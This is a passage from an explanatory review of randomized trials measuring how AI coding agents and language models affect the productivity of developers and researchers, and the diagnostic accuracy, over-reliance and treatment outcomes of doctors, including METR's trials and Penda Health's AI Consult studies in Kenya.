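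The tools used in the trial, whose data end in June 2025, have since changed a great deal. That summer, Denicola was already recommending that developers work differently, by writing detailed instructions, starting many agents in parallel and reviewing their code as it arrives.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give separate estimates for returning and new developers:

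| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero. METR believes AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but considers these numbers an unreliable measure of how much. By then many developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex every day, which changed who joined the trial and what they submitted.

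| Problem | What METR observed | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to take part | More developers would not do half their work without AI | Speedup looks too small |
| Withheld tasks | 30% to 50% of developers kept back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI | Speedup looks too small |
| Lower pay | $50 an hour instead of $150 | Speedup looks too small, because refusing and withholding cost developers less |
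| Unfinished tasks | Some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of them | Speedup looks too small if they abandoned the slowest tasks |
| Several agents at once | Developers did other work while an agent ran | Unclear |
| Different tasks | Some developers took on work that suited agents | Time saved may overstate the value gained |
| Different quality | The code, tests and documentation sometimes differed between conditions | Could go either way |

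Withholding tasks from a trial distorts the result even if the remaining tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks that would each take 60 minutes without AI. With AI, 12 of them take 57 minutes each and the other eight take 30. AI would cut the total from 1,200 minutes to 924, a saving of 23%. If the developer withholds the eight tasks where AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of 5%, which is correct for the 12 included tasks but understates the saving across all 20. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Developers who refuse to join have the same effect on a larger scale, since all of their tasks are missing.

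Unfinished tasks bias the comparison in a different way, because they drop out after random assignment and leave two groups that are no longer comparable. Suppose ten tasks are assigned to each condition. Without AI, five take 30 minutes and five take 90, an average of 60. AI cuts the time for each task by 20%, so the average with AI is 48. If the developer abandons three of the long tasks in the condition without AI, the remaining seven average 47 minutes, and AI appears to save no time. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would correct part of this error, but only to the extent that they can predict which tasks will be slow.

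Task times are also unreliable when developers run several agents at once, as in the example of the three overlapping forecasts, and this could make the estimated speedup too high or too low. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It also thinks that refusing and withholding affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), gives a rough idea of the size of this bias. The speedup was 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as the most favourable cases in the data, which gave a speedup of 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to produce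 a high number, and no calculation can replace the missing data. Even so, 20% is much smaller than the tenfold saving that the participant described for some of the withheld work.

### Better designs for the next trial

METR is considering six alternatives. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that participants more readily accept a few hours without AI. Another is to give everyone fixed tasks, so that people can't withhold the ones that suit AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) combines these two ideas. A company reserved two full days for its robot programmers to work on tasks the researchers supplied, with an agent for half of each day and without it for the other half. The group was too small for statistical conclusions, but the format could work with more people.

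Fixed tasks make a trial less realistic. If the slowdown in METR's first trial came partly from developers' deep knowledge of their own code, a trial with unfamiliar code would not reproduce that part of it. Drawing tasks at random from each project's own backlog would avoid this problem.

Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks. But half of the participants would have to give up AI completely, so more people would refuse to join. As with the forecasting company, such a trial would also need many more participants.

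Observational data include the enthusiasts who are missing from trials. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft and estimated that those who adopted agents merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than they would have otherwise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that merged pull requests per developer at another company rose to 1.5 times their earlier level as AI use grew. Developers at both companies chose whether to use AI, and they may adopt it when they have a lot of suitable work. The second company also produced more code than its reviewers could handle, a problem that a count of merged changes doesn't measure.

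Questionnaires and tests of agents working alone can supplement a trial but not replace it. Questionnaires are cheap to run, but the developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect by 39 percentage points. That error is a reason for caution about METR's 2026 survey, in which respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. Tests of agents working alone avoid the problem of recruiting people because they don't measure people's work.

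### Trials with clear gains

A trial can also avoid refusals by giving AI to people who don't yet use it instead of taking it away from people who do. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial of this kind, which began in March 2026. The researchers recruited quantitative social scientists who had not adopted coding agents, gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months.

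The group with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. They also used AI more in their research:

| Researchers using AI for | With access | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

The gaps in use are only 7 to 11 percentage points, so the trial measures the effect of offering the agent, which may be much smaller than the effect of using it. Six months is also a short time to produce a research paper, and the extra projects may or may not lead to papers later. The design recruits people who are slow to adopt AI, while the people missing from METR's follow-up were enthusiasts. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

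*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial in which a coding agent greatly reduced the time needed to reproduce a published result from a paper's code and data. Five people with master's degrees in data science worked on 20 papers in machine learning and social science. The researchers randomly assigned each person five papers to attempt with Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.4, and five to attempt without AI, for a total of 50 attempts.

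Attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long as those with the agent, so the agent cut the time by about 53%. The true saving was probably larger, because five of the 25 attempts without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of those with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, it did all the work on its own apart from the initial setup. Participants found it most useful for installing software and running the code, which take a long time but need little knowledge of the research.

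The p-value of 0.002 would meet even the stricter threshold, but the five participants were all authors of the paper. The study also did not check whether the reproductions were correct, so it measured the time to finish rather than the time to a correct answer.

These trials are hard to combine because they measured different outcomes. Becker and colleagues measured hours per task, Anthropic counted projects and papers, and Nadgir and colleagues timed attempts. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used about five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support one simple answer for all settings.

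### A data leak behind good metrics

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals a data analysis task that could produce an excellent-looking but meaningless result. The participants were five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers at a large technology company. The task, taken from a real hiring test for data scientists, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. However, the dataset did not record who had left, as noted in the instructions.

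Participants therefore had to invent a substitute for the missing information. For example, an agent might label employees as likely to leave if they work long hours and have few contacts, then train a model to predict those labels from hours and contacts. The model would score very well by recovering the agent's own rule, but its score would not show whether it could predict who really leaves. Data scientists call this error label leakage. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent the whole task in one prompt, it made this mistake by default, and the resulting model had an accuracy of about 90% or more.

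Each participant worked for 30 minutes with GitHub Copilot's agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, while talking aloud. Graders scored the resulting notebook, a document that combines code, results and text, for completeness and validity. The researchers also asked participants how their model was built, to see how well they understood their own work. Finally, participants spent 30 minutes without AI on two related exercises, improving a flawed plan and finding errors in an analysis.

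Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of those models had the leak. None of the 11 people noticed. The researchers divided participants into eight experts and 12 novices according to their own ratings of their data science skills:

| Measure | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models with the leak | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |

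With so few people, the differences in leaks and validity could easily be due to chance. The difference in understanding was larger, though three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them passed the work to several subagents (agents that each handle part of a job) and ran out of time before reading the result. Novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete than experts'.

How people worked was more closely related to the results. Participants who made more of the decisions themselves understood their work better (a correlation of 0.73) but produced less complete notebooks (−0.59). One designer pasted in the task and then asked the agent whether its work met all the requirements. The resulting notebook was fully complete, but the designer could not explain how the model worked. The agent had checked its work against the requirements, and the leak did not violate any of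 them.

Trust in AI, measured before the task, was unrelated to the quality of the notebooks but strongly correlated with how confident people felt about their output afterwards (0.68). This is consistent with poorly calibrated trust, but the study can't easily separate trust from expertise, because the two were correlated (0.51) and only one expert fell into the low-trust group. Novices also overestimated how involved they would be. On a five-point scale from full delegation to full human control, they described their usual way of working as, on average, about one point more hands-on than their behaviour in the session, although the task may have been less familiar than their usual work.

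In the exercises without AI, more than half of the participants caught most of the errors that were visible in the text. For example, 70% objected to an analysis of Copilot use that left out everyone who didn't use Copilot. Hardly anyone caught errors that required comparing a statement with the numbers behind it. One passage treated a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a meaningful negative correlation, and nobody noticed. A reviewer who reads an agent's summary without checking the results would miss the same kind of error.

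Every participant used the agent in the main task, so the study can't show whether the agent caused the leaks or the poor understanding. People working without the agent for 30 minutes might have made the same mistake or not finished a model at all. Applicants had several days for the original hiring test. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

### Understanding the code afterwards

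Two randomised trials tested understanding against a comparison group, although neither involved experts in their usual work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

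All the students then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started from a better website. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent group did worse. That second comparison is weaker evidence, because students who built a good site without an agent were probably stronger programmers to begin with.

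Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a similar loss among 52 developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to PPC Land, a news site, those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz about the concepts they had just used, compared with 67% for those without it, and finished only slightly faster. Developers who asked the AI for explanations instead of handing it the work did not show the same loss. But they chose that approach themselves, so they may simply have been keener to learn.

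## Trials with doctors on written cases

In most randomised trials of AI with doctors, participants read a short written case, called a vignette, and a language model suggests a diagnosis. The doctors judge an answer rather than supervise an agent through a long run. These trials are still useful for evaluating agents because they have the best-developed measures of experts' accuracy and over-reliance. The cases have known answers, graders score the doctors' reasoning without knowing which doctors had access to AI, and researchers can control whether the advice is right.

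### Access to GPT-4 without a clear gain

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also use GPT-4.

For each case, doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The answers were worth up to 19 points, but only four of those were for the final diagnosis and next steps. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that a doctor diagnosed 75% of the patients correctly.

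| | Median score | Median time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 565 seconds |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 76% | 519 seconds |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | |

After statistical adjustment, scores were 2 percentage points higher with access to GPT-4 (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Neither this difference nor the time saving was statistically significant. A modest benefit is still possible, but the trial rules out a large one.

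GPT-4 alone scored higher than both groups of doctors, but the researchers used a prompt they had refined beforehand, while the doctors had no training in prompting. The 92% therefore shows how well GPT-4 did with a good prompt, not the quality of the answers the doctors saw. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have helped the doctors, but they didn't test this.

Results also depend on the task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes another trial, in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, but they spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may explain some of the gain.

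### The same cases with a redesigned workflow

A year later, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse the case, list where its conclusions agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and critique each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with it.

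The researchers randomly assigned doctors to one of two workflows. In the first, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before they answered. In the second, 43 doctors answered with their usual resources, pasted their answers into the system, and then kept or revised them.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, before any AI | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
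| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two workflows was not statistically significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps (confidence interval 1.1% to 16%).

They also took slightly less time, averaging 631 seconds per case compared with 688, though this difference could be due to chance. It became statistically significant when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, but all six came from the group that answered first, so leaving them out may have made the groups less comparable. No group worked entirely without AI, so the trial can't show whether either workflow saves time.

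Doctors in the second workflow answered twice, so the researchers could see when the AI made an answer worse. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). In 11 of those 12, it fell by only one point out of four, but the scoring doesn't measure how much such a mistake could harm a patient.

### Which should answer first

A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may become anchored on it, which is a reason to have the doctor answer first. But Everett and colleagues found that the AI can become anchored on the doctor's answer too. They had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering what the doctor had written. In a sample of 58 cases, they checked how often its supposedly independent analysis included everything on a doctor's list:

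| | AI had not seen a doctor's answer | AI had seen the doctor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the doctor's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| All of the doctor's next steps | 24% | 52% |

If an AI gives a second opinion after reading the doctor's answer, its agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, and the doctor may not realise this. A simple remedy would be for the software to get the AI's analysis before showing it the doctor's answer, instead of relying on an instruction to ignore that answer.

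Doctors who answer first may also be slow to change their minds. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then reviewed a diagnostic agent's suggestions. When their first diagnosis was wrong and differed from the agent's, they corrected it between 35% and 47% of the time. Accuracy also improved substantially in a second workflow, where doctors used the agent while still reasoning about the case. The best time to consult the AI is still uncertain and may depend on whether the doctor or the AI is more likely to be wrong.

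### What the 75% baseline measures

Everett and colleagues' trial had no separate control group. The 75% score for conventional resources comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's analysis. Their scores rose by about 7 points after they saw it, but some of them might have corrected mistakes just by looking at the case again.

The doctors had also seen a demonstration of the workflow, so they knew they could revise their first answers later and may have put less effort into them than into a final answer. This could also exaggerate the 10-point advantage of the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first, because the researchers compared those doctors' final answers with the other group's first answers.

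A trial in kidney medicine shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. The AI group answered before and after seeing the suggestions.

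| | Correct diagnosis among the top three |
|---|---|
| AI group, before the suggestions | 25.4% |
| Control group, no AI | 37.2% |
| AI group, after the suggestions | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

GPT-5 appears to add 32 points compared with the AI group's own first answers, but only 20 compared with the control group's answers. Less careful first answers or chance differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. The 20-point figure is the better estimate because the control group's answers were final.

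The best way to isolate the effect of the AI is to give both groups a second look at their cases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), every doctor first diagnosed five cases from memory, then reassessed them with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model called RaDaR. Both groups had a second look, so that alone can't explain a difference between their final answers.

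Everett and colleagues attribute their better results to the redesigned workflow, because the scores for doctors without AI and for GPT-4 alone were similar to those in Goh and colleagues' trial. But the doctors in the later trial were also more used to AI. Everett and colleagues report that only 8% of them had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. To test the workflow, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to either the redesigned system or an ordinary chatbot.

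### Deliberate errors in the advice

Trials of mostly accurate advice provide little evidence about how doctors respond to bad advice. In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. But those 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was right, so the figure probably overstates how well doctors resist wrong suggestions.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

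Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a case with an altered recommendation. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis instead and cited a test result that was not in the case.

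| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups got sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The effect on doctors who read a flawed recommendation was therefore probably even larger.

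However, this loss may not all be automation bias. The comparison group had good advice on the same three cases, so a doctor who spotted an error and ignored it would still have had less help than the comparison group. Such help can raise scores considerably. In another trial by Qazi's team, cited by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors who also had AI training scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. A third group without AI in the trial with misleading advice would have shown how much of the loss came from that advice and how much from missing help. As Bihorac points out, that trial also can't show how much the course helped, because everyone took it.

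Bihorac describes an earlier US study, led by Sarah Jabbour, that did measure how accurate clinicians were without AI. When 457 clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. This is clearer evidence that bad AI advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice.

Doctors may also make the same mistake as the AI without having seen its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant analysed every conversation, but doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched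 it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden.

Counting every match as over-reliance would give a rate of 56%, but seeing the suggestions accounts for only about 17 percentage points of that, and even this difference was not statistically significant. Running the agent in the background for the control group would be just as useful in other fields, because it shows which errors experts tend to make without seeing its suggestions.

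Experience seems to give doctors some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, which may have increased over-reliance.

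### Helping doctors reject wrong advice

Telling doctors to distrust AI in general could also make them reject good advice, which some may already give too little weight. In an experiment with 372 Danish family doctors, DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) found that an AI diagnosis influenced them less than an equally informative rapid test. By contrast, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that internal medicine specialists adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from an AI or a human. These results don't show whether doctors can tell good advice from bad.

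Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to improve that ability. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also got a two-part nudge. The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second showed an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models from different families.

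Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The researchers tested both parts of the nudge together, so it is unclear which one helped.

The traffic light reminds doctors to be careful, but it also gives them the opinion of three other models. Those models may be good at spotting errors that researchers inserted on purpose but could be much worse at spotting natural ones, since models with similar training data may make the same mistakes. The light would then be green when the doctor most needed a warning. Researchers would need to compare the results for flawed and sound recommendations separately to tell whether doctors became more discerning or just more sceptical.

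Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, made this comparison for explanations. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was right:

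| Format of the advice | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. This fits the comparison with radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses, but not with those who saw a single diagnosis, who followed wrong advice about as often as the reasoning group. The reasoning group's advantage over the single-diagnosis group seems to have come from following correct advice more often, and from GPT-4 being right in 80% of their cases, compared with 75% for the single-diagnosis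 group. The figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format.

### Faster diagnoses that were no more accurate

An AI tool can also save time without improving accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a medical language model approved for sale in the European Union. They randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with the tool or with their usual methods. Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists.

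| | With Prof. Valmed | Usual methods | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | |
| Top diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |

Neither difference in accuracy between the groups of doctors was statistically significant. Dividing time by accuracy, doctors with the tool took about half as long per correct top diagnosis (282 seconds, compared with 589 without it). This calculation leaves out the consequences of wrong diagnoses, which made up about two thirds of the diagnoses in each group.

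This trial also shows why a separate control group is useful. Doctors in the AI group were right 22% of the time before using the tool, so comparing their final answers with their own first answers would have suggested a gain of 11 points.

Their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Before using the tool, they were on average 39% confident and 22% accurate. Afterwards they were 57% confident and 33% accurate, so the gap grew from 17 points to 24. Exploratory analyses showed substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance.

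How researchers score confidence can affect such conclusions. The trial of RaDaR used the average absolute difference between a doctor's confidence and the result, scored as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. This measure can reward overconfidence. A doctor with a 70% chance of being right has an expected error of 0.42 when reporting 70% confidence, but only 0.30 when claiming to be certain. The Brier score, which squares the difference, gives 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

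AI does not always make doctors faster. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate but took 505 seconds per case instead of 287. They also outperformed the model alone, which the doctors in the larger trials did not:

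| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | −16 points |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | −2 points |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | −5 points |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% | −20 points |
| Knitza and colleagues | 35% | 33% | 33% | −2 points |

The small negative values could easily be due to chance. The larger ones show that doctors often failed to use good advice. In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had offered the right diagnosis.

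### What written cases leave out

These scores don't show that an AI could replace doctors in a clinic. By the time a doctor or a model reads a vignette, someone else has interviewed and examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which findings to include. In the forecasting example, this would be like giving the analyst and the agent data that a colleague had already cleaned. Everett and colleagues add that language models may have an advantage on vignettes because their training data often include text in that format.

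Goh and colleagues used only six cases and left out simple ones and extremely rare diseases, so their results may not carry over to the mix of patients who come to a clinic.

In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations, doctors had to decide what to ask, which is part of the work that written cases leave out. The AI assistant received only the conversation, so a poor interview gave it poor information. With the assistant, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it, but consultations took 10.7% longer. However, the doctors had no other diagnostic aids, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. The patients were language models, which may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened or confused person would. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

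A written case also ends when the doctor submits an answer. In a clinic, a doctor who is unsure can order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again next week. These steps may correct a wrong diagnosis before it does harm, but they take time and money. Researchers need trials with real patients to find out whether better answers lead to better health.

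## A trial in Kenyan clinics that audited overrides

Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model during visits with real patients. Clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and are not doctors, provide most of the care. Their electronic record system includes AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what they write. AI Consult is not fully an agent because it reviews a person's work rather than carrying out a task itself. But clinicians can reject its advice, and researchers have checked whether they were right to do so.

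### How AI Consult works

The first version of the tool, from 2024, gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Some clinicians asked only about cases they found difficult, so the tool could not catch their mistakes in cases that seemed easy.

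The second version, launched in January 2025, runs automatically. The software sends the record to the model whenever the clinician finishes a key part of it, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medication (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

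| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | Possible serious error | Acknowledge the alert before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the record, which triggers another check, or continue without changing it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a useful yellow alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until an alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

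### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly selected half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table covers the main study period, which began in March. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the reported reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

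| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

In the first month, clinicians often left the problems behind red alerts uncorrected. Penda then coached them and showed them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the comparison group, where the software generated alerts but hid them, the share stayed at about 40%. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and a campaign to get clinicians to use it.

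The raters judged only the written record, which is a weakness because AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement in care may have come from better notes. The raters also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29.

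The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients responded. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Treatment failure in the 2026 trial

A second study used patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The study enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed up by phone 3 and 14 days after the visit. It counted a case as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher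 level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases were failures without knowing which officers had the tool.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, meaning that the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower with the tool after adjustment. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the result was not statistically significant.

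The two results can point in opposite directions because the adjusted ratio accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. In simplified form:

log(odds of failure) = a + b × tool + clinic effect + officer effect

Here b is the effect of having the tool, and the adjusted odds ratio is e^b. The clinic effect matters if one clinic sees sicker patients than another and the tool is more common there. Suppose a trial had only two clinics:

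| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool cuts the failure rate by a fifth in each clinic, yet the overall rate is higher with the tool because most of its patients attend Clinic B, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

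The real trial had similar imbalances. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. These imbalances probably caused the reversal, but the article doesn't report the failure rates by clinic that would confirm it. Randomising officers separately within each clinic, as Penda did in the 2025 study, would probably have made the groups more even.

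Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the effect at each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because their model pulls every clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### Too few failures to detect a modest benefit

The trial had almost 10,000 patients but only 196 treatment failures, and the precision of the result depends mainly on the number of failures. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. They attribute the limited precision partly to a lower event rate than they had expected, but the control group's rate of 2.0% matched the plan. The more serious problem was that they assumed the tool might halve the number of failures even though officers could ignore it.

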